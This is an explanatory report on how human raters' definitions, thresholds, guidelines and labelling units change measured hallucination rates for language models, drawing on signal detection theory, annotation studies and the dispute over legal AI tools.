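# How human raters label hallucinations, and how their thresholds change the measured rate

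## What raters are asked to judge, and what a threshold is

A language model hallucinates when its output contains something that its source or the facts do not support. For example, a summary gives the wrong date, or a chatbot cites a court case that never took place. Researchers and developers use the hallucination rate, the share of outputs with such content, to compare models and to judge whether one is fit for fields like medicine or finance. The rate is usually based, directly or indirectly, on human labels. A rater reads an output, compares it with a document or with the facts, and labels it hallucinated or sound. Researchers also use automatic detectors, but they generally test these against human labels. The rate therefore depends on the model, on what raters take "hallucination" to cover, and on how much it takes for them to apply the label.

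An invented news item shows both. The source text:

> Staff at the Eiffel Tower walked out on Monday in a dispute over pay, and the tower closed to visitors. The operator said it hoped to reopen on Wednesday.

A model's summary of it:

> The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, closed on Tuesday because of a strike over pay. The operator expects to reopen it on Wednesday.

"Tuesday" conflicts with the source. The year 1889 is correct but is not in the source. "Expects" loosely paraphrases "said it hoped" and is somewhat more certain.

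Two careful raters, Ines and Tom, could label this summary differently without either of them misreading anything. Tom flags only the day, because the year is true and he considers "expects" close enough. Ines flags the day, the year and "expects", because her job is to compare the summary with the document, which gives no year and describes a hope rather than an expectation. If they give one label to the whole summary, they agree, since both flag it for "Tuesday". If the day is corrected to "Monday", they disagree again, because Ines still records a hallucination and Tom records a sound summary. A model that produced only summaries like the corrected one would have a hallucination rate of 100% under Ines's labels and 0% under Tom's.

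### Source and fact

Ines made a source-grounded judgement, which compares the output only with a given document. A factual judgement compares the output with what is true in the world, and the year is correct by that standard.

The rule raters apply can change the measured rate a great deal. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained raters to read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four neural summarisers of the time wrote most of the summaries, and BBC journalists wrote the rest. A summary counted as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article, though paraphrases and anything that could be inferred from the article were allowed. When a summary was counted only if all three raters had marked at least one word in common, the hallucination rate was 73% to 79% for the four systems and 77%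 for the journalists.

The journalists were presumably not making things up. Their sentences were the introductions to the articles, and they often contained true information that the rest of the article did not repeat. In a second round, raters checked the flagged machine summaries using Wikipedia and Google Search (a summary that contradicted its article still failed). For the best system, about 65% of summaries were neither faithful to the article nor factual, compared with 73% that failed the source-grounded rule. Maynez and colleagues left the journalists out of this round because they presumed their sentences were factual. If they were right, a factual rule would have lowered the journalists' rate from 77% to about zero, leaving it far below the best system's, whereas the source-grounded rule put the two only four points apart.

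The factual rule is not necessarily better. A hospital may not want a summary of a patient's notes to include true facts from elsewhere. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may add true facts, but favoured allowing them when they improve the summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that such additions can improve a summary.

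Source-grounded judgement has a further division inside it. Contradicted content conflicts with the source, while unsupported content is merely not found there. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give this an exact form. Let D be the document, E outside knowledge about the world, and s a sentence of the summary. Then s is:

- contradicting, if D implies that s is false (D ⊨ ¬s);
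- fabricated, if D implies neither s nor its negation, and D and E together do not imply s either;
- "Out-Dependent", if D alone does not imply s but D and E together do.

Knowledge of the language is not part of E, so a rater may rely on what words mean. Under these definitions, "Tuesday" is contradicting and "completed in 1889" is Out-Dependent. The label for "expects" depends on whether the rater thinks hoping to reopen on Wednesday amounts to expecting it, and the definitions cannot settle that.

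Older work often uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" instead. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source and an extrinsic one adds new material. These categories overlap with "contradicted" and "unsupported" but do not match them exactly. One of their intrinsic examples describes Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. They count it as a hallucination because the article does not confirm it, so this report would call it unsupported.

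### Cohen's kappa

When two raters label the same outputs, researchers often measure how well they match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

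Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical example in which obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart rate recordings as abnormal or normal. The same arithmetic applies when raters label summaries as hallucinated or not.

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
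| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The two doctors agree on 17 of the 20 recordings, so pₒ is 0.85. Doctor A calls 30% of them abnormal and doctor C 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.33 / 0.48, or 0.69.

C flagged every recording that A flagged, and three more. Nothing in the table suggests that the doctors saw different things in the recordings, and C may just need less evidence to call a recording "abnormal". Vanbelle and colleagues call such systematic differences a matter of rating style. The calculation of chance agreement in kappa allows for these differences, but the three recordings still count as disagreements, and the kappa of 0.69 doesn't show why they occurred.

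### Skill and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, treats a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart and their readiness to say "yes" as separate quantities. When the theory is applied to hallucination, each output gives the rater a weak or strong impression of inconsistency. Hallucinated outputs give stronger impressions on average than other outputs, but the two groups overlap because some hallucinations are subtle and some outputs without hallucinations look odd. The rater flags every output whose impression exceeds a cut-off, which is the rater's threshold. The rater's skill, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

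Two rates describe the outcome. The hit rate is the share of real hallucinations that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs they flag. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) had already applied the same model to other raters of text, people who label social media posts as bullying or harassment.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are truly hallucinated. Impressions of the sound outputs follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while impressions of the hallucinated ones have mean 2 and follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation. The table gives the expected results for three cut-offs, with counts calculated from unrounded rates.

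| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hallucinated outputs flagged (of 100) | Sound outputs flagged (of 900) | Measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 20 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 143 | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 93 | 278 | 37.1% |

The hit and false-alarm rates in the bottom row come from the standard illustration of the theory in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). The outputs and the rater's skill are the same in every row, but the measured rate rises more than fivefold because the cut-off changes.

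Most of the rise comes from the sound outputs, because there are nine times as many of them. If π is the true share of hallucinated outputs, then

measured rate = π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate

and with π at 0.1 the false-alarm rate carries nine times the weight of the hit rate. Lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0.5 catches 9 more real hallucinations and adds 135 false alarms. A rater who flagged more or less anything that looked off, with a cut-off at 0 (the impression that an average sound output leaves), would report a rate of 55%.

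The measured rate can be correct even when many labels are wrong. With a cut-off of about 1.7, it matches the true rate of 10%, but the rater misses 39 of the 100 hallucinations and flags 39 sound outputs.

A difference in thresholds can also lower kappa. If two raters get exactly the same impression from each of the 1,000 outputs, but one has a cut-off of 2 and the other a cut-off of 0.5, they disagree on 30% of the outputs and their kappa is about 0.23. Someone who saw only the kappa could easily make the mistake of thinking that one of them needed more training in spotting errors.

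Outside text labelling, there is decent evidence that thresholds vary between people and respond to instructions. Stanislaw and Todorov cite analyses of jury decisions in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. They also report that in 1949 radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because their thresholds differed. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the positive ones with a high one.

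To separate a rater's skill from their threshold, a researcher needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If a rater catches fewer hallucinations this month than last, they may have got worse at spotting them or become stricter about what to flag. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain that a loss of skill lowers the hit rate and raises the false-alarm rate, while a stricter threshold lowers both. This test fails if the rater had hardly any false alarms to begin with, because the false-alarm rate then has almost no room to fall. To calculate skill, the researcher converts each rate into a position on the normal curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the hit position. In the first two rows of the table, rates of 50% and 2.3% give 0 − (−2) = 2, and rates of 84% and 16% give 1 − (−1) = 2, so the skill is the same.

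### What the model assumes

The example gives both groups of impressions the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard that assumption as particularly suspect, and it can be tested with graded answers but not with plain yes/no labels. Hallucinations may vary more than sound outputs do, since the word covers both a slightly wrong surname and an invented paragraph. If their spread were 1.5 instead of 1, the same subtraction would put the rater's skill at 2.0 with a cut-off of 2 and at 1.5 with a cut-off of 0.5, even though only the cut-off had changed. Some versions of the theory, such as the one in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, let the spreads differ. The assumed shape of the curves can also be wrong. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that the simple model will misplace the threshold if the impressions form three clusters.

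Better statistics can help with those problems, but they help less with the assumption behind "of which 100 are truly hallucinated", which is that each case has a fixed true label before anyone has chosen a rule. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) starts from signal detection theory to describe human labelling, but says the theory leaves out several issues that arise when people judge concepts rather than sights or sounds. One of these seems to be what the concept covers. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compares human labels with those of language models on summarisation benchmarks, and attributes the many conflicts partly to different ideas of what counts as a hallucination. This explanation is an interpretation, not a measurement, but other data also suggest it.

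Ding and colleagues sorted 2,044 summary sentences into their classes. About 15% were contradicting or fabricated, and another 9% were Out-Dependent. One Out-Dependent sentence says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times, while the source says only that he collected his sixth green jacket. A golf fan knows that the jacket goes to the winner and may not notice that the source leaves this out. The same labels yield a hallucination rate of 15% if true additions don't count and 24% if they do. The gap was wider for OpenAI's GPT-5, with 6% of its sentences contradicting or fabricated and another 16% Out-Dependent or ambiguous.

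A few cases have no single answer even after the rule is fixed. One summary in the same collection says a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if "in 2007" dates the protests, but not if it dates the move. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) argues for filtering out such cases before anyone scores a summary. These cases made up fewer than 1% of the sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled, though that figure comes from only two graduate students and one collection of documents.

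The choice of rule can be treated as one more threshold only if everyone ranks the faults in the same order. Ding and colleagues treat it roughly this way when they test automatic detectors. They rank their classes from contradicting up to explicitly supported, and choose the point at which "faithful" begins. Ines and Tom would disagree about the ranking. Ines would say the year is the worse fault because nothing in the source bears on it, while Tom would say "expects" is worse because the year is at least true. No pair of cut-offs on a single scale reproduces both orderings, so they would need a rule about true additions before telling either of them to be stricter or more lenient could make them agree.

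## Writing the instructions: which departures count

Ines and Tom disagree about the year 1889 because nobody has told them whether true additions count as hallucinations. One sentence of written instructions would settle that. The instructions also need to cover inferences, hedged guesses, plain mistakes and harmless slips, and the choice made for each one changes the label on some outputs.

Readers of published research often can't find out what instructions the raters had. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. They automatically searched 12,418 papers from seven conferences and two journals in computational linguistics and found 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation. They ranked these by how often the terms appeared, went through the top 150 and kept 67 in which people had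 judged hallucinations in text. Six of those reused labels from earlier work. The other 61 contained the 64 evaluations, as three papers had two each. The ranking favours papers that focus on hallucination, so other papers in the field may well report less than these do.

The definitions in the literature varied along three axes:

- the grounding criterion, which is what the output has to agree with (the input, outside knowledge or the rest of the output);
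- the verifiability standard, which is whether content has to conflict with that or merely lack confirmation;
- the granularity, which is whether raters give a yes/no label or sort errors into types.

The first axis is whether raters compare the output with the source or with facts, and the second is whether the content is contradicted or unsupported. Schmidtová and colleagues could not tell what raters had compared the output with in 11 papers, and they found the definitions generally vague on the second axis.

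Five of the 64 evaluations had no definition of hallucination. The survey found guidelines for 46, instructions to annotators for 25 and examples for only six. One definition gave a score of 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct, gibberish also gets this". According to the survey's text, 27 evaluations gave no figure for agreement between raters, but its charts imply 20, perhaps because seven named a measure without giving a result. Of the 37 that gave a figure, only two had low agreement by the survey's standards, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some studies with poor agreement left the figure out. Their own survey has no agreement figure either, because a single author coded each paper before two of them rechecked everything.

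### Contradicted or merely unsupported

The verifiability standard probably matters most, because models often add material that the source neither confirms nor denies. A workable instruction is:

> Mark each statement "supported", "contradicted" or "not stated". Use only the document. A true statement that the document does not make is "not stated".

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, had raters use these three answers to check a model's claims against patients' notes. On the guideline card, they warned raters that a medically correct statement can still be "not stated", and asked them not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. Three labels let a researcher later calculate the rate with or without unsupported content, so readers have to check which rate is reported. Jang and colleagues define a "contextual inconsistency"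 as a claim that the source contradicts or omits, but their published rate covers only contradictions.

The card also covers claims that the document leaves something out. Suppose a model correctly writes "the note does not mention hypertension". One rater might answer "not stated", since the note has nothing on hypertension, and another might answer "supported", since the claim is right. Jang and colleagues treat it as a claim about the document, so it is supported if the document lacks the item and contradicted if the document has it.

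In the Attributable to Identified Sources framework, by Rashkin and colleagues, raters first check that they understand what the output means in its context. Then they put "according to the source" in front of it and ask whether an ordinary reader of the source would agree. If an article doesn't support the date, "According to the article, the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" fails, even though the year is correct. The test therefore counts unsupported content as a departure from the source, as well as content the source contradicts. If the article itself gives a wrong date for an event, a summary that repeats the mistake passes.

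Raters can still disagree about what words mean. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition for hallucination detectors, raters similarly judged whether a reference text supported all the information in the output. One disputed case depended on whether "cigarette" covers anything a person can smoke or only tobacco. The organisers accepted that speakers may reasonably disagree about this.

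### Paraphrase and inference

Almost every summary rewords its source, so raters need to know how far the rewording can go.

> Accept a rewording that keeps the meaning, and anything that must be true if the document is true. Do not accept what is merely likely.

Under this wording Tom would have to flag "expects", because an operator can hope to reopen on Wednesday without expecting to. He would not have to flag it if the instruction accepted whatever a sensible reader would assume.

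The line between "must" and "likely" often depends on what the rater knows. In a comment on Reiter's blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, a reader gives the example of a patient with diabetes. If the notes record type 1, a summary may call the patient insulin-dependent, because that follows from the diagnosis. If they record type 2, it doesn't follow, and the same words are a hallucination unless the notes mention insulin dependency elsewhere. A rater without medical training could easily give both summaries the same label. The commenter also points out that no factual statement can do without some basic inferences, such as that a patient has exactly one heart, and raters should not flag these.

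Some disputes of this kind appear only once raters start work. Reiter describes a basketball report in which "the Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage". Some readers took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two, and only some readers considered the sentence a hallucination. A pilot is useful because it can reveal such terms in time for the instructions to define them.

### Hedged guesses and admissions of ignorance

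A model that doesn't know an answer can say so, guess with a warning or guess without one. For *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), three annotators used a one-page codebook with five codes to label responses about things that did not exist. The examples in this table are made up and concern a fictional treaty, the Hartwell Protocol.

| Code | What the response does | Example |
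|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denies that the thing exists | "There is no Hartwell Protocol." |
| 1 | Admits that it can't confirm the thing | "I can't verify that this treaty exists." |
| 2 | Covers the topic but not the thing | "Treaties usually need ratification." |
| 3 | Accepts the thing cautiously | "The Hartwell Protocol reportedly banned lead paint." |
| 4 | Accepts the thing outright | "The Hartwell Protocol banned lead paint." |

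The codebook has two warnings for raters. A response that says nothing about the invented thing scores 2, not 0, and one that uses "reportedly" or "according to" scores 3, not 1. The second warning is useful because "reportedly" sounds like an admission of doubt, but a reader will still believe that the invented treaty exists.

A simpler rule treats expressed doubt as an excuse:

> Flag a false or invented claim only if the answer presents it as fact. If the answer expresses doubt, record an error instead.

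*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind from a competition for detecting hallucinations in Arabic answers. One of the competition's datasets, HalluScore, has 17 models' answers to 827 questions. The dataset's two annotators labelled a wrong answer an error, not a hallucination, if it included hesitation or an admission of insufficient knowledge.

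Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 25 are wrong without any warning and 15 are wrong but hedged. HalluScore's rule gives a hallucination rate of 25%, and a rule that flags every wrong answer gives 40%. The lower figure is defensible because a hedge warns the reader to check. But a developer could reduce that figure to zero by making the model express doubt in every answer, without making it any more accurate, so the overall error rate should be reported alongside it.

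Annotators of the competition's other dataset, HalluTruthQA, followed a stricter rule. They flagged a response if any claim in it was incorrect, fabricated, unsupported or misleading, even when the main answer was right, and the published guidelines have no exception for hedging. The organisers combined the two datasets for half of the competition. If the annotators applied both rules as written, a hedged wrong answer would be labelled sound in one dataset and hallucinated in the other, so no detector could learn one rule that fits both.

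### Ordinary errors

Some mistakes have nothing to do with the source or the facts. *AraHalluEval* (2025), another study of Arabic models, counted grammatical errors as hallucinations only if they caused misunderstanding, and gave raters counterexamples to illustrate the distinction.

> Ignore spelling and grammar unless they change what a sentence means. Count a wrong name, number or date as a hallucination.

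The second half of that wording is worth including, even if it seems obvious, because some researchers do the opposite. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built PRISM, a system that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model was following. To measure how many of the listed instructions were hallucinated, they used an LLM judge, which is a language model that labels another model's output. Their rules told the judge to treat a listed instruction as grounded if the prompt, the response or the list of true instructions had anything of the same type, even if the details were wrong. For example, if the prompt asked for three paragraphs and PRISM listed "write five paragraphs", the judge would not count a hallucination. It would count one only if nothing in the material set any limit on length.

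This was sensible because they scored missed instructions separately, and a wrong number already lowers the system's score there. But under a rule limited to contradicted content, "five paragraphs" would be a clear hallucination, while an invented instruction that conflicted with nothing would not count. In one comparison, Gressel and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 2.0% for PRISM. That rate leaves out wrong numbers and names of this kind, so it would be a mistake to compare it with a rate from a study of summaries.

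### Harmless departures

Reiter mainly objects that most academic work treats all hallucinations alike. If a consultation summary wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but if it wrongly reports that the patient's wife was vomiting, probably nothing happens. He argues that a system with more hallucinations can be the better choice if fewer of them do damage.

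A rule about harm can also add cases. Reiter quotes a basketball report that said Marc Gasol had led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because it misleads readers, although each statement is literally true. One definition that Schmidtová and colleagues collected covers missing or incorrect information that could lead to treatment errors after a patient leaves hospital. It counts such omissions as hallucinations, and arguably excludes an invented detail that no doctor would act on.

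It is safer to collect both judgements:

> Flag every departure. Then mark whether someone who relied on it could come to harm.

Raters who skip the first step and flag only what seems harmful are making a guess about readers they have never met. A second person who wants a rate for a different use, say a legal one, can't recover the cases they left out. (Some labelling schemes instead give harmless departures a grade of their own, such as "benign".)

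### What agreement between raters shows

Researchers usually judge their instructions by whether raters agree. PRISM's raters began with a kappa of 0.532 on hallucination labels. Gressel and colleagues then revised the rubric to distinguish unsupported additions from acceptable paraphrases, implied constraints and minor differences in wording. Kappa was 0.746 on a second set of 113 listed instructions.

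The revision may well have helped, but this was not a controlled comparison. The second set contained different, possibly easier items, the raters had had some practice by then, and nobody labelled that set with the old rubric. The procedure also favoured a high final figure, because the team planned to keep revising and trying new batches until kappa reached 0.70, so a lucky batch would have ended the process. The numbers are also small. If both raters flagged about 10% of 113 items, a kappa of 0.532 would mean nine or ten disagreements and 0.746 would mean about five.

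Revising the guidelines does not always lead to high agreement. For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), researchers ran a pilot with 17 annotators and used their disagreements to rewrite the guidelines. Three annotators then labelled each response in the full dataset, and their agreement was between 0.39 and 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters. Jang and colleagues had an unusually careful guideline card, and their two raters were co-authors of the paper, but the kappas were only 0.41 to 0.44.

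HalluScore's annotators agreed far more closely, with kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the model. This may be partly because they had a verified answer to compare each response with, whereas Jang's raters had to search through clinical notes. The task may matter more than the wording of the instructions, but these studies differ in too many ways to tell.

Even a kappa of 0.98 would not show that HalluScore's rule is the right one. Two raters told to flag every answer that contains a number would agree perfectly. A sample question from the competition asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. He graduated in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. A model answered "In the year 1945", and the dataset labels this as hallucinated. That seems reasonable, since the answer accepts a false premise. But if another team asked its raters only whether the year was correct,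 they would all pass the answer, so both teams could report a kappa of 1 while giving it opposite labels.

### Different instructions for the same outputs

A proper test of wording would randomly split raters into two groups and have them label the same outputs using different hallucination instructions. None of the studies described here did this. One paper in Schmidtová and colleagues' survey ran two evaluations with different definitions and guidelines, but the survey does not compare their results.

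The closest test of how rewording the instructions changes labels used an LLM judge. After human raters had agreed on final labels for the 113 items, Gressel and colleagues compared the judge's labels with theirs and got a kappa of 0.441. They then rewrote the judge's prompt to penalise unsupported goals, prohibitions and added conditions more explicitly, and kappa rose to 0.705. The new wording is the likely cause, since the items and human labels stayed the same. However, the team wrote the second prompt after seeing how the first had done on these items, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. People may also respond to a rewritten instruction differently from a language model.

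The nearest evidence on people comes from other kinds of judgement. Stanislaw and Todorov, for example, cite jury research in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed how readily jurors convicted. Such findings make it plausible that a sentence in a guideline could shift raters' thresholds, but they don't show how much a hallucination rate would change.

An experiment comparing a broader instruction with a narrower one should include some outputs that should get the same label under both. If raters given the broader instruction also flag more of those outputs, its wording has made them more willing to flag in general, as well as changing which departures count.

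### The dispute over legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale published *Hallucination-Free?* in May 2024. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and put them to the legal AI tools Lexis+ AI, made by LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI, made by Thomson Reuters. Each hallucinated more than 17% of the time. The 2025 journal version gives a range of 17% to 33%.

Both versions use the same definition, which counts a response as hallucinated if it contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. The 33% is the rate for Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which the first version did not test, and is nearly twice the rate for Ask Practical Law AI. In its first reply, *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters had objected that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for research into primary law, and said that it had recommended the Westlaw product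 to the researchers and given them access. Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, writes that the revised study came out a week after the original.

The definition does matter when comparing the study's figures with the vendors' claims. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that "linked" means a user can review the reference through a hyperlink, and that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. The advertised claim covers the citation, not the legal advice around it. In one of the study's examples, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion regulations, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A working link to *Casey* would satisfy the advertised claim because the case is real, but the response is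 still a hallucination under the study's definition.

Thomson Reuters executives did not share a single definition of hallucination. One claimed that hallucinations were down to "nearly zero", but Magesh and colleagues point out in the first version of their study that the executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another had defined them as plausible responses that are completely false. When the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, it answered that she wanted to protect copyright owners. She had actually joined the majority. The part of the answer that the study quotes doesn't invent a case or a statute, so the first executive's definition might not cover it.

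Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported that, after the revised study appeared, Thomson Reuters claimed about 90% accuracy for the Westlaw product, against 42% in the study. Thomson Reuters said it had used hundreds of real-world questions and had two lawyers grade the answers. The Stanford team had written its questions partly to expose weaknesses. Because both the questions and the grading differed, nobody can work out from the published figures how much of the gap comes from the definition.

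Whether non-answers count in the total changes the measured hallucination rate. Magesh and colleagues put refusals, and factual claims without citations, in a separate class called "incomplete". More than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses were incomplete and over 17% were hallucinated. Leaving out the incomplete responses keeps fewer than 40% of the total, and raises the hallucination rate to more than 42%. Lexis+ AI hallucinated at about the same rate overall, but 65% of its responses were accurate, so the same calculation gives about 21%, half the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

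### One answer under four rules

Suppose someone gives a model the news item about the Eiffel Tower and asks why the tower closed. It replies:

> Staff at the tower, which was completed in 1889, went on strike over pay. I'm not certain, but I think they walked out on Tuesday.

The source has the walkout on Monday and has nothing about when the tower was completed.

| Rule | What counts against the answer | Label |
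|---|---|---|
| Contradicted content only | "Tuesday" | Hallucinated |
| "According to the source" | "Tuesday" and "1889" | Hallucinated |
| HalluScore's rule, if the rater can confirm the year | Nothing, because the answer hedges the wrong day | Not hallucinated |
| PRISM's rule, adapted to answers | "1889", because the source has no completion date of any kind | Hallucinated |

Three of the rules give the answer the same label for different reasons, so their labels can differ once the developer changes the model. If the model learns to write "Monday", the answer becomes sound under the first rule but stays hallucinated under the second and fourth. If the model drops the year and keeps "Tuesday", the answer passes under PRISM's rule even though the day is still wrong.

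## Choosing the unit and the evidence

After deciding which departures count, a team has to choose how much text each label covers and what raters may check it against. Both choices can change the hallucination rate even when raters agree about every word. Take the first summary of the Eiffel Tower story:

> The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, closed on Tuesday because of a strike over pay. The operator expects to reopen it on Wednesday.

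Tom flags "Tuesday" and nothing else, but the rate depends on the unit he labels.

| Unit | What the rater does | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Gives the summary one label | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | Labels each sentence | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Claim | Labels each separate statement | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Span | Marks the exact words at fault | 1 of 23 words | 4% |

The four claims are the completion date, the closure on Tuesday, the strike as its cause and the expected reopening. Someone who counted the closure and its day separately would have five claims and a rate of 20%.

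### What raters do, and how well they agree

A single label for the whole response is the quickest to record, though a careful rater still has to check every statement. *LongEval* (2023), a guide to evaluating long summaries, reviews 44 papers, 37 of which had raters judge the whole summary at once. In its own experiments, raters who judged small pieces of a summary agreed more closely than raters who scored the whole summary. Part of that gain may be statistical, because a score built from many small judgements varies less than a single rating.

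*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) labels answers sentence by sentence. For each one, a rater finds the relevant passage in a reference document, chooses a type (no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or no factual content) and corrects the sentence if necessary. This typically takes 20 minutes per answer, although the answers average fewer than three sentences. Labelling all the nearly 4,400 answers by hand would have taken one person about 1,470 hours, so GPT-4 drafted the labels and people corrected them.

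Before raters can label claims, someone has to split the text into them. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 divided biographies into individual claims and the researchers marked each one true or false. The paper points out that using a smaller unit does not determine which labeling rule to apply. Ines and Tom would still label "Completed in 1889" differently, even though it is a single claim.

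Small units don't guarantee that raters agree. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), kappa was 0.88 for claims about sums of money, 0.66 for less conspicuous explicit claims, and only 0.45 for implicit ones. Raters hesitated even over faithful paraphrases of wording such as "remained stable".

Raters who mark spans also have to decide where an error starts and stops. According to *Enoki* (2026), they often mark a phrase that contains the error instead of the smallest wrong part. If one rater marks "Tuesday" and another marks "closed on Tuesday", they agree about the error, but their intersection over union (the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked) is only one third.

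*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) reports agreement at several levels for one collection of Arabic answers. Kappa was 0.92 on whether a response had a hallucination, 0.86 on its broad type and 0.80 on its exact type. The spans had an intersection over union of 0.83, which can't be compared directly with a kappa. The second group of raters reviewed labels that experts had already made, which probably raised all four figures. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers models that describe images, also measures agreement on presence, type and span separately. Raters agreed more at one level when the comparison included only cases on which they already agreed at another.

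Researchers can turn fine labels into coarse ones, but turning coarse labels into fine ones introduces errors. *CORTEX* (2026) had only sentence labels for one dataset, so it marked every token (a word or part of a word) in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In the Eiffel Tower summary, this method would mark 15 words as hallucinated when only one is wrong.

### From sentences to responses

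Suppose each sentence has a probability p of being flagged, independently of the others, and one flagged sentence condemns the response. The probability that a response of n sentences is flagged is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, then at least one hallucination will appear in 14% of three-sentence responses, 40% of ten-sentence responses and 64% of twenty-sentence responses. A model that writes longer answers will therefore have a higher share of responses that contain a hallucination, even if its sentences are no worse.

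Independence means that a flag on one sentence does not change the chance of a flag on another. Without that assumption, if 5% of sentences are flagged and every response has ten sentences, anywhere from 5% to 50% of responses could be flagged. The response rate is 5% if every sentence in a flagged response is flagged, and 50% if no response has more than one flagged sentence.

Hallucinations seem to cluster within an answer. In the English answers that Ji and colleagues labelled, a sentence was hallucinated 58.5% of the time if an earlier sentence had been, and 14.6% of the time if none had. If those probabilities applied to three-sentence answers, and the first sentence also had a 14.6% chance of being hallucinated, about 21% of sentences and 38% of answers would be flagged. If sentences were independent, the same sentence rate would result in 50% of answers being flagged.

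Ji and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that hallucinations accumulate as an answer goes on, but some of it must come from how they built the dataset. For each question they collected one answer from GPT-3.5, which had a reference document, and one from a weaker model without one. In English, about 9% of sentences in the GPT-3.5 answers were hallucinated, against 57% in the weaker model's, so an early hallucination is a strong sign that the weaker model wrote the answer. Even if sentences were independent within each group, in an equal mix of the two groups the second sentence would be hallucinated about 51% of the time when the first was, and about 24% of the time when it wasn't.

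### RAGTruth

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model receives documents and is supposed to answer from them. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark hallucinated spans in 17,790 RAG responses from six models. The models used three web passages to answer everyday questions, summarised news articles, or wrote overviews of restaurants and bars from a table of details and some reviews. Raters sorted the spans into four types, which these simplified examples illustrate.

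| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The restaurant does not take reservations | It takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded | It is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeaway | It offers takeaway and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A customer praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

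The invented happy-hour times look at least as blatant as the invented delivery service, so raters may have found the distinction between "evident" and "subtle" hard to apply.

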